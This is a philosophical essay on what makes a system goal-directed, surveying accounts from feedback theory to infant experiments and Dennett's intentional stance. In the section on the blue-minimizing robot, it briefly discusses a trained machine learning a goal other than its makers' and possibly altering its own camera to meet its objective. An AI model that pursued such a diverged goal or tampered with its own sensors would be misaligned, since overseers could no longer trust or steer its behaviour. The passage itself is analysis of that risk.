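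The kidneys meet this condition. Some people lack the hormone that makes the kidneys save water, and their kidneys keep passing water even when their blood is too concentrated. The lamp-following robot watchman also meets it, because the robot would turn away from the same lamp if the engineer connected each light sensor to the wheel on its own side. The marble does not meet it, because its position in the bowl determines which way gravity makes it roll.

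But if someone turned the bowl upside down, the marble would roll away from the centre, much as the rewired robot turns away from the lamp. Nagel needs a reason to treat the wiring as part of the robot but the bowl as outside the marble. If the system is the marble and bowl together, it is much less obvious that orthogonality excludes it.

The system-property view clearly separates a machine's goal from its maker's. Tugby explains that, for its defenders, a designer's intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a goal. A system that came together by accident could still have a goal if it behaved in the right way, and a weapon could home in on innocent people even though its designer never intended it to. If a machine's goal depended on its maker's intention, it would be hard to say what that weapon was aiming at.

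### A program that carries the goal

Mayr explained goal-directed processes by an evolved program, like the one he attributed to salmon, that both starts the process and specifies its endpoint. He thought that feedback makes such a process more precise but doesn't explain why it is goal-directed. He called a program "open" if learning can modify it.

Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed but doesn't seem to have a goal. He also pointed out that nobody can see the program, so when we judge that a salmon is heading for its home stream, we must be going by something else, presumably its behaviour. Okasha rejects this second argument because how we recognise a thing may differ from what makes it that thing. For example, people recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about atomic numbers.

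Okasha's own objection is stronger. Mayr needs the program to start the process, but genes react to their surroundings. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg develops into a male or a female. Mayr could call the turtle's program open, but the program would still not settle the endpoint. Okasha thinks Mayr's view rests on a computer analogy and favours genetic causes over environmental ones without argument.

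He suggests replacing the program with an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the endpoint. This works well for the watchman with stored coordinates but less well for a tadpole, because something in its genes would have to represent an adult frog, and whether genes can represent such a thing is controversial.

### Goals and functions

The philosopher Larry Wright used freshwater plankton to show that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function, the benefit it evolved to provide. The plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps. He took the function of the movement to be a steady supply of oxygen, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

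Okasha corrects the biology, noting that light is the plankton's main cue but that the advantage selection favoured is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. The distinction between what the behaviour tracks and its selected function still holds. Plankton in a tank with no fish should still respond to a lamp, even though they have nothing to escape from.

Things that can't have goals can also have functions. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what goal they are pursuing. In many other cases the function and the goal coincide, as when a bird dances to attract a mate. Even then, selection favours the dance both because it attracts a mate and because the mating leads to chicks, and Okasha notes that picking one of these effects as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

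### Guidance from outside

Mayr looked for the source of direction inside the organism, but the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea look outside it. Their paper *An externalist teleology* (2021) argues that goal-oriented things always get their direction from a field, a larger physical structure that surrounds them. For example, a ship's noise forms a field around a torpedo. The noise is present wherever the torpedo starts or drifts, so the field explains both how the torpedo can get back on course (persistence) and how it can find the ship from many places (plasticity).

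McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept that internal machinery matters. A young sunflower has parts that bend its stem, but which way it bends depends on the sun. Under a fixed greenhouse light, sunflowers stop turning from east to west. Embryos are a harder case because genes seem to direct their growth from within. McShea and Babcock reply that the genes in a single cell carry no information about where that cell is in the embryo. Cells release substances that form gradients across the whole embryo. These gradients lie outside the cells they guide, and in a fruit fly they guide where the head and limbs form.

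McShea and Babcock accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-oriented, as is a hurricane that restores itself over a warm ocean, a conclusion Nagel tried hard to avoid. Both have goals only to a low degree, because they contain few levels of nested fields, whereas a dung beetle contains many. The theory still excludes many things, such as a thrown ball, which doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind, and an old mechanical watch, which, if it runs slow, stays slow until its owner resets it. A modern watch that corrects itself using the time from a phone does qualify.

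The theory's own example, the dung beetle, also shows where the theory is weakest. The beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, so that other beetles can't steal it, and uses the Milky Way to keep straight. Two beetles can leave the same pile in opposite directions under the same sky. The Milky Way helps each of them hold its line but doesn't explain why the lines differ, so something in each beetle must explain the difference.

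Hill, Oderberg and colleagues make a similar objection in *Mistakes in action* (2025), using the worm *C. elegans*. Some of the bacteria around it are food, but others are dangerous and may smell like food. Worms that approach the dangerous bacteria can learn from the experience to avoid the smell. The bacteria have not changed, so the field alone can't explain why the worms now move away.

### Markers and mistakes

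The worm made a mistake when it crawled towards dangerous bacteria. Hill and colleagues think the possibility of mistakes is what goal-oriented activities have in common. Such an activity can happen too early, too late, too weakly or in response to the wrong thing. They don't think such mistakes require beliefs, desires or consciousness, and their main example is blood clotting.

The goal of clotting is to prevent dangerous blood loss after an injury, but platelets, the cell fragments that form the clot, cannot detect an injury directly. A damaged vessel exposes collagen, a large protein, and the platelets respond to a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along it. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, which is a physical thing that is distinct from what the behaviour is directed at but reliably goes with it, so that an organism can use it to reach its goal. When platelets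 meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery, they may form a clot where there is no injury, and the clot may block the artery.

Markers can stop an activity as well as start it. The goal of eating is to get nutrients to the tissues, but that takes hours, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Animals stop eating partly because their stomachs stretch, which is a quick and fairly reliable sign that they have eaten enough.

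The difference between a marker and what it stands for also explains mimicry. A Venus flytrap smells like food, and it eats flies that follow the smell. Because a fly responds to the smell rather than to the food itself, anything that produces the smell can exploit the fly.

The account covers whole organisms, colonies and parts of organisms such as the immune system. It would exclude the marble, which can't roll to the bottom by mistake. It doesn't cover machines, because Hill and colleagues define markers in terms of organisms. That looks somewhat arbitrary, since a torpedo that chases a noisy decoy has surely gone wrong in much the same way as the fly. However, the fly's error is bad for the fly, whereas the torpedo has gone wrong by the standards of the people who launched it.

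Hill and colleagues assume that organisms have goals, such as getting food and avoiding predators, and their definition of a marker already mentions goal-directed behaviour. They can therefore describe how clotting serves survival, but they haven't explained what makes survival a goal. They would say that biologists need to describe goal-oriented behaviour before trying to explain it. That is reasonable, but they give no argument against someone who doubts that there are any goals.

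### Organisations that maintain themselves

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama try to explain where the standard comes from. They belong to a tradition that bases it on how a living thing continually maintains itself. A heart ought to pump because the other organs depend on its pumping, and it depends on them. If it pumps too slowly, the whole system is in danger. The standard comes from how the body works now, unlike a selected function, which comes from evolutionary history.

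They extend this idea from organs to behaviour. A habit strengthens itself each time someone acts on it, but they think real standards appear only when many habits depend on one another. Someone's nail-biting may keep itself going for decades without supporting anything else she does, and they compare an isolated habit like this to a parasite. A baby, however, has to sit up to reach well and reach to grasp, and if she stopped reaching, her grasping would get less practice. Reaching badly is then a failure because of its effect on the rest of the network of habits.

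Within such a network, Barandiaran and Rama set three requirements for goal-oriented behaviour. The baby's movement must begin as an action aimed at something, such as a cup. It must adjust if someone slides the cup sideways. It must also end appropriately, which could mean that she grasps the cup and goes on to something else, keeps trying, or gives up in a way that fits with her other activities.

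This account fits people better than Nagel's does, because giving up can count as an appropriate ending. Okasha objects that plasticity and persistence describe much human behaviour poorly, since people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it. Barandiaran and Rama can accept that these people had the goal while they were pursuing it.

The organisational view has the drawback that it attributes goals to a much narrower class of systems. On this view, neither a thermostat nor a torpedo has goals of its own, because a thermostat doesn't sustain itself by keeping a room warm and a torpedo that works properly destroys itself. A hurricane helps to keep itself going, but McShea and Babcock observe that it doesn't produce and maintain its parts in the mutually dependent way that the view requires. They count this against the view because they think it leaves out simple goals in things that aren't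 alive.

### Which goal is it?

All of these accounts need a way to determine which goal a system has, as well as whether it has one. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse, although we assume that it is waiting for a mouse.

Tugby shows why it is hard to explain what the cat is waiting for by what it would do in other circumstances. We might say that a cat waiting for a mouse would chase one that appeared until it caught it. But suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer it some salmon, and the cat would go for the salmon. The cat was still waiting for a mouse, although it wouldn't have caught one. We could add that the cat would catch the mouse unless something got in the way, but if "something" covers anything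 that would stop the cat, this is true whatever the cat does. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and that doesn't mean it was waiting for cream.

Tugby suggests taking seriously the idea that having a goal is a real property that can't be reduced to facts about what a system does or would do. The cat's goal would then explain why it would chase a mouse, rather than just being the fact that it would. This avoids the counterexamples, but it doesn't help us find out whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird.

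The problem is much less serious for blood than for cats. With blood, an experimenter can disturb one quantity at a time and see which ones the body restores. Using the lamp to separate light from oxygen is a similar test for the plankton. A cat has many possible goals and switches between them, as the two-resource robot did when someone covered the water. Testing what the cat would do in different conditions reveals the range of things it might pursue, but not which of them it is pursuing now. To find that out, we probably need to know something about its internal state. Okasha concludes that it is better to appeal to internal factors directly than to keep trying to define goals by behaviour. He adds that feedback alone can't explain how a salmon could head for a stream that has dried up.

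The newer accounts narrow down the possible goals without identifying a single one. If the smell of mice comes from the hole and there is no cream nearby, field theory can rule out cream as the goal, but it can't easily determine whether the goal is a mouse or a meal. The plankton present the same problem. For Wright, their goal is constant light. On Hill and colleagues' account, the light would more naturally be a marker and the goal would be safety. The lamp experiment fits both descriptions, since plankton that follow an artificial light could be reaching their goal or making a mistake about it.

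### One kind or several?

Okasha also doubts that goal-oriented processes form a natural kind, meaning a class whose members share an underlying nature, so that studying some teaches us about the others. The usual examples include a tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a leg, a salmon swimming home and a person writing an article. Each tends to reach an endpoint despite disturbances. But learning how the salamander regrows its leg would teach us nothing about how the salmon finds its stream. Okasha suspects that we may group these processes together only because of how they strike us, which would support projectivism.

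If Mayr's program existed, it would give the class a common nature. McShea and Babcock suggest instead that each member is a small thing guided by a larger field around it, but they define fields so broadly that it's unclear how much we learn about salmon by finding that embryos have fields too. Hill and colleagues suggest that the members share the possibility of making mistakes, and they warn against building a mechanism into the definition. Some birds sing from a genetic program and others learn their songs, so a rule that only programmed behaviour has goals would settle by definition a question that biologists should investigate.

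Negative feedback is more plausibly a natural kind than goal-directed systems as a whole. Rosenblueth and colleagues used what they knew about machines that overshoot to form a hypothesis about the cerebellum, and a natural kind should allow this sort of inference. But this kind would exclude the snake's strike, and perhaps much of embryonic development.

Goal-directed systems may have goals independently of how we see them, even if they don't form a natural kind. The wings of bats, beetles and aeroplanes have very different structures, and studying a beetle's wing muscles won't teach anyone much about a jet, but it is still a fact about each wing that it produces lift. Similarly, it could be a fact about both the salmon and the salamander that they correct departures from a certain path, even if they do so by different means.

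## The view that all talk of goals rests on intention

A woman runs along a platform to catch the 8.10, not knowing that the railway cancelled it ten minutes ago. There is no train to guide her as a ship's noise guides a torpedo, and she will never reach the end state she is heading for. Her goal is still easy to identify, because she wants to catch the 8.10 and believes that it is about to leave. The want came before the running and can cause it. It also determines which goal she has, even if an onlooker can't tell whether she is running for the train or for a coffee stall on the platform.

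A theory that starts from wanting can therefore easily explain cases that are hard for theories of feedback and organisation. Nagel called this theory "the intentional view", and Okasha notes that Nagel, who rejected it, saw why its account of causes appealed to people. Despite the name, most versions claim that goals depend on wants, and only some require intentions in the strict sense.

### Wanting and what resembles it

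In *Teleology*, the philosopher Andrew Woodfield (1976) tried to give a single account of purposes, goals and functions in people, animals and machines. He held that our core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve it, and that we also have a broader concept, which applies to any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting.

The robot watchman with stored coordinates is a plausible example of the broader concept. Its coordinates specify where it should end up, help to get it there, and stop driving its movement once it arrives, just as a want to be at the charging plate would. The lamp-following version contains nothing that does this, so on Woodfield's view, saying that its goal is to reach the lamp is at best loose talk.

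It is harder to say how much resemblance is enough. A want for coffee combines with beliefs about where the coffee is, competes with other wants, and sometimes bothers the person who has it. The coordinates do little of this. Woodfield could accept that the broader concept has vague boundaries, as most extended concepts do.

*Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, a critical paper that Cambridge put online in 2022, challenges the theory's core concept, desire, by denying that people desire all their goals. A conscript digging a trench, for example, has a finished trench as his goal but may hate the work. Woodfield could reply that the conscript wants the trench as a means of avoiding punishment. But if "want" covers anything a person sets out to do, however reluctantly, it comes close to meaning "intend". For people, at least, the theory might work better with intention as its core concept.

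### The value of the end

In *Goal-Directed Systems and the Good*, Bedau (1992) begins by contrasting a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which has a goal, with a pendulum returning to rest, which does not. Systems theories were meant to explain such contrasts in purely descriptive and quantitative terms. Bedau objects that they leave out the value of the end. Grubs are good for the woodpecker, but coming to rest does nothing for the pendulum. Even precise measurements of how the two respond to a push would not capture that difference.

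Bedau's point would explain why Nagel had so much trouble excluding the marble in the bowl. But it supports the intentional view only if the end is good because someone wants it. A seedling needs water even though it presumably wants nothing. If "good" means beneficial, the point fits the organisational view at least as well, since that view's standards depend on what keeps a living thing alive.

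Human behaviour is a reason to take a "good" goal to mean one that the agent wants, or one that looks good to the agent at the time. A smoker who walks through the rain to buy cigarettes has a goal that harms her, so it is good only in this sense.

The same ambiguity affects Woodfield's account, which he used the idea of good to unify. According to *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, "good" means desired when he explains purposive behaviour or what an artefact is for, but beneficial when he explains biological functions. The paper also criticises him for missing the difference between being good and appearing good. If these criticisms are right, he has given two different accounts using the same word, and only the account of behaviour and artefacts rests on wanting.

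### Meaning what one says

Montefiore based his case at the Oxford seminars on the claim that meaningful speech makes no sense without intentions. Suppose a station announcer and a parrot both produce the words "the 8.10 is cancelled". The announcer is telling the passengers something. If she has read out the wrong line, she can say it isn't what she meant, and if she knows the train is running, she is lying. The parrot can't mean something else or lie. A description that mentioned only the sounds and their causes would leave out what makes the announcer's words an announcement.

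This is a good argument against leaving intentions out of the study of people. It also counts against McFarland's suggestion that science might not need them, since he presumably intended to convey something by writing it. But the argument doesn't extend to salmon. Anyone who says that a salmon is heading for its home stream intends to convey something, but so does anyone who says that granite is hard, and the granite's hardness doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions.

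### Goals that belong to makers

A corkscrew is for opening bottles because its maker wanted people to be able to open them, even though the corkscrew itself wants nothing. On the maker reading, all artefacts get their goals this way.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* warns against attributing the maker's goal to the machine. Alexander's robot scans its surroundings with a camera as it moves and fires its laser wherever the amount of blue in view exceeds a threshold. An onlooker would conclude that it is trying to rid the world of blue.

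Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. Next he imagines covering the robot's camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue. The robot neither resists the lens nor corrects for it, and starts shooting yellow things. Even if it had a side module with human-level intelligence that understood holograms, it would keep firing as its program specified.

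Alexander suggests that the US Department of Homeland Security may have built the robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. In that case, the goal was the department's, and assigning it to the robot is "a confusion of levels".

The hologram doesn't by itself prove that the robot lacks the goal. A fly that follows the smell of a Venus flytrap fails to find food, but we can still say that it was looking for some. A better reason is that nothing in the robot registers whether there is less blue than before. It would keep firing in the same way even if every shot doubled the amount of blue, whereas a torpedo measures its error and reduces it.

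Alexander also imagines the robot as a surgical one that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye. Suppose a hospital and the department each built a robot to the same design. The maker reading implies that one aims at tumours and the other at terrorists, although both would shoot the same hologram. The maker's goal explains why each robot exists and why someone set its threshold for blue, but it doesn't help us predict the next shot once we know the program.

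### When nobody writes the rule

Alexander's robot runs a program that someone wrote and anyone can read. Engineers could instead train a robot by trial and error, strengthening whichever internal settings were active each time a blue object disappeared. That robot might learn the same rule, to fire at anything blue, and Alexander's verdict would then apply to it unchanged.

But it might end up more like a robot that Wei Dai describes in the comments on the essay. This robot models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and ranks outcomes with blue cells as worse. It behaves the same way as the original robot, but it contains a representation of an outcome that guides what it does, which is much closer to a want. Wei Dai asks what such a robot actually wants, given that the real world is not a grid of coloured cells. One commenter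 guesses that it wants as few blue cells as possible according to its own model, and another points out that it could achieve something similar by altering its camera.

So the fact that a machine learned its behaviour doesn't settle whether it has a goal. Learning does make it riskier to infer the machine's goal from its makers' goal. If every blue object in training was also round, the robot might learn to shoot round things, and knowing that the engineers wanted to get rid of blue objects would mislead us about the robot's goal. Alexander's charge of confusing levels therefore still holds, and may even be stronger. His claim that the robot only executes its program becomes less informative, because that program may include a model of the world and a preference among outcomes.

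Someone can be the source of a goal, and perhaps responsible for what comes of it, without having it. Shepherds have long chosen which dogs to breed from, but hardly anyone thinks that a sheepdog's urge to herd belongs to the shepherd. A defender of the maker reading could say that the robot's goal is still the engineers' because they chose what to reward, but that choice doesn't by itself make the goal theirs.

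### The tadpole

Nagel objected to Woodfield's theory using the example of a tadpole turning into a frog. The tadpole has no maker, and it doesn't seem to want to be a frog. Nagel argued that if anything inside the tadpole represents the adult frog, it is presumably some complex part of its genetic material, which doesn't resemble a desire or a belief in any useful sense. He considered metamorphosis a clear case of a process with a goal, so he concluded that Woodfield's theory was too narrow. Okasha agrees that growing into a frog is not much like deliberately pursuing something.

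Woodfield could try to extend the analogy to the tadpole's genes. Like a want, they help to cause the process and, in some sense, specify how it ends. But where a person goes for coffee depends on where she believes it is, and nothing in the tadpole's development seems to correspond to that belief. If the resemblance were enough without it, a cake recipe would be something like a desire for cake, since it also helps to cause a process and specifies how it ends.

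A better reply for Woodfield is that the tadpole's development has no goal in either the core or the broader sense, and that people talk as if it had one because the process looks like a pursuit. Nagel's objection works only if we are already sure that metamorphosis has a goal. Okasha gives us reason to be less sure by pointing out that biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed", although they talk about functions all the time.

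This reply narrows Woodfield's theory and leaves him to explain why so many biologists and philosophers who did write about goals included embryos and tadpoles among their examples.

### Goals that observers project

Projectivism provides one explanation, because the items on the list may have nothing in common except how we react to them. In Okasha's examples, a firefly's mating display looks like the behaviour of something consciously aiming at an end, and an immune system's production of T cells looks like the work of a designer with an end in mind.

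Okasha considers projectivism compatible with Woodfield's view, but different evidence bears on each. According to Woodfield, the firefly's display has a goal only if the state that produces it resembles wanting. If biologists looked inside the firefly and found no such state, he would have to withdraw the claim that the display has a goal. The projectivist would not have to change anything, because on that view we attribute a goal to the firefly owing to our reaction to it, which might stay the same. To test projectivism, psychologists would need to study the observers. They could, for example, show people unfamiliar processes and find out whether people attribute goals mainly to those that look deliberate.

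Projectivists can also disagree about whether scientists should stop talking about goals. Some think such talk is an anthropomorphic mistake, while others think it is useful even though it isn't literally true. For example, biologists sometimes say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the mothers know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. A biologist can use this story to work out when killing offspring would be advantageous, without believing that rats reason this way.

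On this view, people project their own experience of aiming at things, so intention still comes first. That makes the view less radical than McFarland's 1989 claim that human goals are a delusion too. Okasha doesn't think that all goals in animals are projections. He argues that if inner representations cause much of what people do, then our shared ancestry and similar nervous systems are good reasons to think that such representations also cause some of what other animals do.

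The main difficulty for projectivism is that a shared reaction may be a response to something real. People first sorted hot things from cold ones by how they felt, and the hot things turned out to have something in common. For goals, the common factor might be the inner representation that Okasha proposed in place of Mayr's program.

### What one-year-olds expect of a circle

If the concept of a goal is built on the concept of wanting, one might expect children to understand wants before goals. Experiments with infants suggest that they may understand goals first.

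Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, showed infants a computer animation in which a small circle jumped over a rectangle and touched a larger circle. They repeated the animation until the infants were used to it, then removed the rectangle and measured how long the infants looked at two new events, since infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. In one event, the small circle jumped as before, although nothing was in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

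The infants looked longer at the jump, though they had seen that movement many times and had never seen the straight path. For a control group, the rectangle had been behind the small circle from the start, so the jump had never cleared anything. These infants looked about equally long at both events. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports these results together with those of a 1999 follow-up. The difference in looking time was statistically significant at 9 and 12 months, but 6-month-olds did not show it.

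Gergely and his colleagues first concluded that one-year-olds take Dennett's intentional stance. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, replied that the infants had attributed only a goal to the circle. They argued that when something turns left to follow a target that has turned left, there is no need to add that it believes turning left will work.

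A year later, Csibra and Gergely (1998) defended a similar position in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. They proposed that infants relate an action to an end state and to the physical obstacles in the way. The end state explains the action if the action is the most sensible way to reach it in the circumstances. An infant can make this connection without thinking about the circle's mind. They illustrate the difference with two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only an outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of the chicken.

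Csibra and Gergely think that children develop intentional explanations out of goal-oriented ones because outcomes and obstacles can't explain everything. Suppose a girl sees her father reach into an empty tin for a biscuit. The real tin doesn't explain his action, but she can make sense of it by imagining a biscuit in the tin and treating that imagined situation as something in her father's head. The imagined situation becomes his belief, and the outcome he is heading for becomes his desire. They compare this step to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which let mathematicians take square roots of negative numbers.

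This reverses Woodfield's order, making the bare goal the core and wanting the extension. The evidence is indirect, though. Csibra and Gergely admit that they can't show that the infants attributed no mental states. They rely partly on the fact that infants pass the circle test well before children show the first signs of understanding beliefs. They also proposed testing autistic children, who have particular difficulty with tasks about other people's mental states. If these children had no trouble with the circles, that would suggest that understanding goals doesn't depend on understanding minds. Nobody had run this test when they wrote.

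Even if they are right about infants, people can learn a concept before they learn the one it depends on. A child can recognise coins before she has any idea of money, but a coin is still a coin only because there is money. Woodfield could say that the adult concept of a goal depends on wanting in the same way, but if one-year-olds think about goals without thinking about wants, he could not say that doing so is impossible.

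The experiments don't show that there are goals in nature, because the small circle had no goal and only moved as a programmer had arranged. The infants were either mistaken about it or picking up the programmer's goal, so the result fits projectivism and the maker reading fairly well. The researchers found the same effect even after removing the cues that the circle was alive or moving by itself. However, the fact that infants see goals in circles doesn't mean that rats have none.

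### How later work qualifies the result

In a study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants of 6 and 9 months watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. After the experimenter swapped the toys' positions, the infants looked longer when the hand took the other toy than when it took the same toy from its new position. Butterfill (2021) points out in *Goals and Targets* that the infants may have connected the hand with a target, the toy, without distinguishing between grasping the toy and pushing it away. A goal includes what the agent is to do with the target, so the study may not show that infants track goals. Better evidence comes from a study in which an experimenter either seemed to drop a ball while offering it to an infant or pulled it back to tease. Infants of 9 months responded differently in the two cases, but 6-month-olds did not.

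Older infants also take account of a person's circumstances when they copy her. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, had a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 75 per cent of the infants who had seen her do this with her hands free tried it too. Only 27 per cent did so if she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands, presumably because most of this group thought she had used her head only because her hands were occupied. But the study had just 27 infants, and all of them also touched the lamp with a hand at some point.

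The idea that infants look for the most sensible action also has problems. The lecture notes *Pure Goal Ascription* consider someone who walks to the sink and puts a cup in it. Throwing the cup would take less effort, so the principle must weigh effort against the chance of success. It must also exclude side effects, because walking across a room is an efficient way to use up energy but people seldom do it for that reason. The notes suggest counting only outcomes that are typically desirable for agents of that kind. This reintroduces desire into an account meant to avoid it, although an infant could know what such agents usually pursue without attributing a desire to this particular agent.

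Infants may recognise some goals without reasoning about them. Clarke, in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, cites a study in which three-month-olds adjusted their posture within about a tenth of a second when an adult began reaching to pick them up. People need at least that long to identify a speech sound. Clarke suggests that we perceive some goals rather than infer them, but he allows that the infants may have been responding to simpler cues in the movement.

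Other researchers think that infants understand actions by drawing on their own ability to perform them. Three-month-olds who had used sticky mittens to pick up toys later passed a version of Woodward's test, while infants without that experience did not. But *Knowing before doing*, which pooled data from 650 infants too young to reach for things, found that other factors had stronger effects, including whether the action visibly changed something when the hand made contact.

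Some psychologists still defend the original interpretation of the circle experiment. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) hold that infants are born with a system for working out the mental states behind actions. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports some evidence for this view from an experiment with toy-seeking rabbits. When the rabbits knew the toy they wanted had moved to a new box, infants spent about 58 per cent of their looking time on the rabbit that opened that box. When the rabbits wrongly believed it was still in the old box, infants spent about 57 per cent on the rabbit that opened the old one. These preferences were modest, but they depended on what the rabbits believed and not just on where the toy was. The circle experiment can't settle the dispute, because an infant who thought the small circle wanted to reach the large one would also be surprised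 by the needless jump.

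## Intention as a pattern visible only at a higher level

On the pattern reading, an agent's intentions are found in what it does over time, whereas Woodfield looked for wants inside the agent and the maker reading locates intentions in whoever built it. If the pattern reading is right, someone could know everything about a runner's nerves and still miss what she is trying to do, because the description is too detailed to show it. Taylor had much of this idea in 1967, when he defended his book against Noble's objection.

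### Taylor and Noble

Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* attacked behaviourism, which explained what animals and people do by stimuli and responses, and defended explanations that cite purposes instead. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, builds on the book's central idea. If G is an animal's goal, then whenever its situation and the way it is built mean that doing A will soon get it G, it does A, whatever A is. For example, a rat whose goal is food presses a lever when pressing would bring food and pulls a chain when pulling would.

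The philosopher Anthony Kenny introduced Noble to Taylor's book and encouraged him to write a critique, which the journal *Analysis* published in 1967. Noble objected that Taylor seemed to allow different behaviour without any neural difference, so that a woman could run for her train one morning and stroll the next with her nervous system in exactly the same state. Taylor replied that each behaviour can have its own corresponding neural event even if only the behaviours form a pattern that explains anything.

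For example, each morning from Monday to Wednesday, the woman might arrive at the station just as the guard is about to close the doors.

| Day | What happens | Muscles her nerves drive | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The platform is quiet, so she shouts | Chest, throat and tongue | Getting the guard to wait |
| Tuesday | A loud announcement is playing, so she waves | Shoulder and arm | Getting the guard to wait |
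| Wednesday | A crowd hides her, so she texts a friend on the train | Fingers and thumb | Getting the guard to wait |
| Thursday | She is early and sees a friend across the tracks, so she waves | Shoulder and arm | Greeting a friend |

If we group the days by what she is doing, the first three belong together, and we can predict that on a noisy Friday with her arms full she will find some other way to hold up the train. If we group them by muscle movements instead, Tuesday goes with Thursday, and we learn nothing about why she waved on either day. This doesn't require a gap in the physical explanation, since her brain is surely doing different things on those two days even though her arm moves in much the same way.

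Noble answered that this made the issue conceptual. The answer mattered because Taylor had treated the choice between mechanism and purpose in his book as an empirical question, and had found that there was not yet enough evidence to settle it. If both sides agree that every B has its E, they can agree about every recording anyone will ever make and still disagree about which series explains the behaviour.

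How disordered the neural events are remains an empirical question. The muscles in the table are an easy example of disorder, but a physiologist would look further up, in the brain, and might find one kind of activity that occurs on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday but not on Thursday. The neural series would then be as orderly as the behavioural one. There is some reason to doubt that physiologists will find such a pattern. According to *No Intentions in the Brain* (2019), Uithol and colleagues argue convincingly that the processes that start and control actions are too dynamic and too sensitive to context to fit the concept of an intention.

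Even so, part of the dispute remains conceptual. A reductionist could list every neural state that has accompanied getting a guard to wait and call the list one kind of state. Researchers cannot determine from neural recordings whether such a list should count as a pattern.

The Oxford group eventually stopped treating this as the main issue. In their introduction to the 1989 book, Montefiore and Noble report agreement that nobody can draw a hard line between the empirical and the conceptual in general. They thought it better to ask which kind of consideration should carry more weight in a given context. They also report finding no way to sort behaviour into intentional and non-intentional by observation, however detailed, so they asked instead why people use intentional concepts and whether anyone needs them.

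### Causes, explanations and puzzles

Noble held in 1989 that intentionality is responsible for our actions but that intentions do not cause neural events. This can sound like a contradiction, since running for a train involves many neural events. A calculator helps make sense of it. When someone enters 7 + 5, the circuits alone cause the display to show 12. The fact that 7 + 5 = 12 is not an additional cause acting on the circuits, but it explains why the calculator, an abacus and a child counting on her fingers all give the same answer.

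Wilkes agreed with him that intentions are not causes of the same kind as nerve impulses, but she wanted to know what the explanation was meant to do. The seminar's members had written of goals "causing", "explaining", "guiding" and "being responsible for" behaviour, and she pointed out that these are not synonyms. If one purpose of an explanation is to remove puzzlement, a good explanation depends on what the person asking finds puzzling. A doctor who asks why the woman's left leg drags as she runs needs to hear about nerves, while a friend who knows that she hates running and asks why she is doing it needs to hear about the 8.10.

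This is why Wilkes doubted that the two kinds of explanation are often true rivals. Noble now says he fully agrees with her on this.

The two kinds of explanation sometimes compete, though. If the woman's arm goes up on the platform because she is having a seizure, "she was waving at the guard" and "the seizure raised her arm" both answer the question of why it went up, but the first answer is false. Wilkes's point explains why the two kinds of explanation are usually compatible, but it doesn't establish when an intentional one is true.

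Many philosophers also think that Noble and Wilkes conceded too much by separating intentions from ordinary causes. Brewer, in *Levels of Explanation and the Individuation of Events*, argues that we give a causal explanation when we say that someone picks up a glass because she is thirsty and sees that it contains water. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a well-known argument for this view. The woman on the platform may have two reasons to run, since she wants to catch the train and also wants to get away from a talkative neighbour. If she runs only to catch the train, something must make that her reason for running. The obvious answer is that only her desire to catch the train caused her to run, and anyone who denies that wants are causes needs a different answer.

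The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie offers a compromise, following Fred Dretske. She treats intentions as structuring causes of action rather than triggering causes. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it explains why the press rings a bell rather than turning on a light. Similarly, the woman's decision last night to catch the 8.10 might explain why the sight of closing doors makes her sprint today, when on another day she would ignore them. In Pacherie's model, the long-range plan keeps its own form of control after she starts to run, alongside more immediate intentions, including those that control the movements themselves.

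Noble could then say that intentions never act like nerve impulses without having to say that they cause nothing. This also limits what neuroscience could disprove. Schurger and Uithol (2014) distinguish the everyday idea of intentions as causes of future actions from the theorists' idea of intentions as causes of immediate ones, and challenge only the latter. A decision made last night could still influence today's actions even if no separate intention occurs in the brain just before each step.

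### The intentional stance

Dennett turned the pattern reading into a general method of prediction. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, summarises his three "stances". Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a thing from its make-up and the laws of physics, which works well for a rock sliding down a slope. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, as most people do with their computers. The intentional stance has four steps:

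1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what its beliefs imply will get it what it wants.

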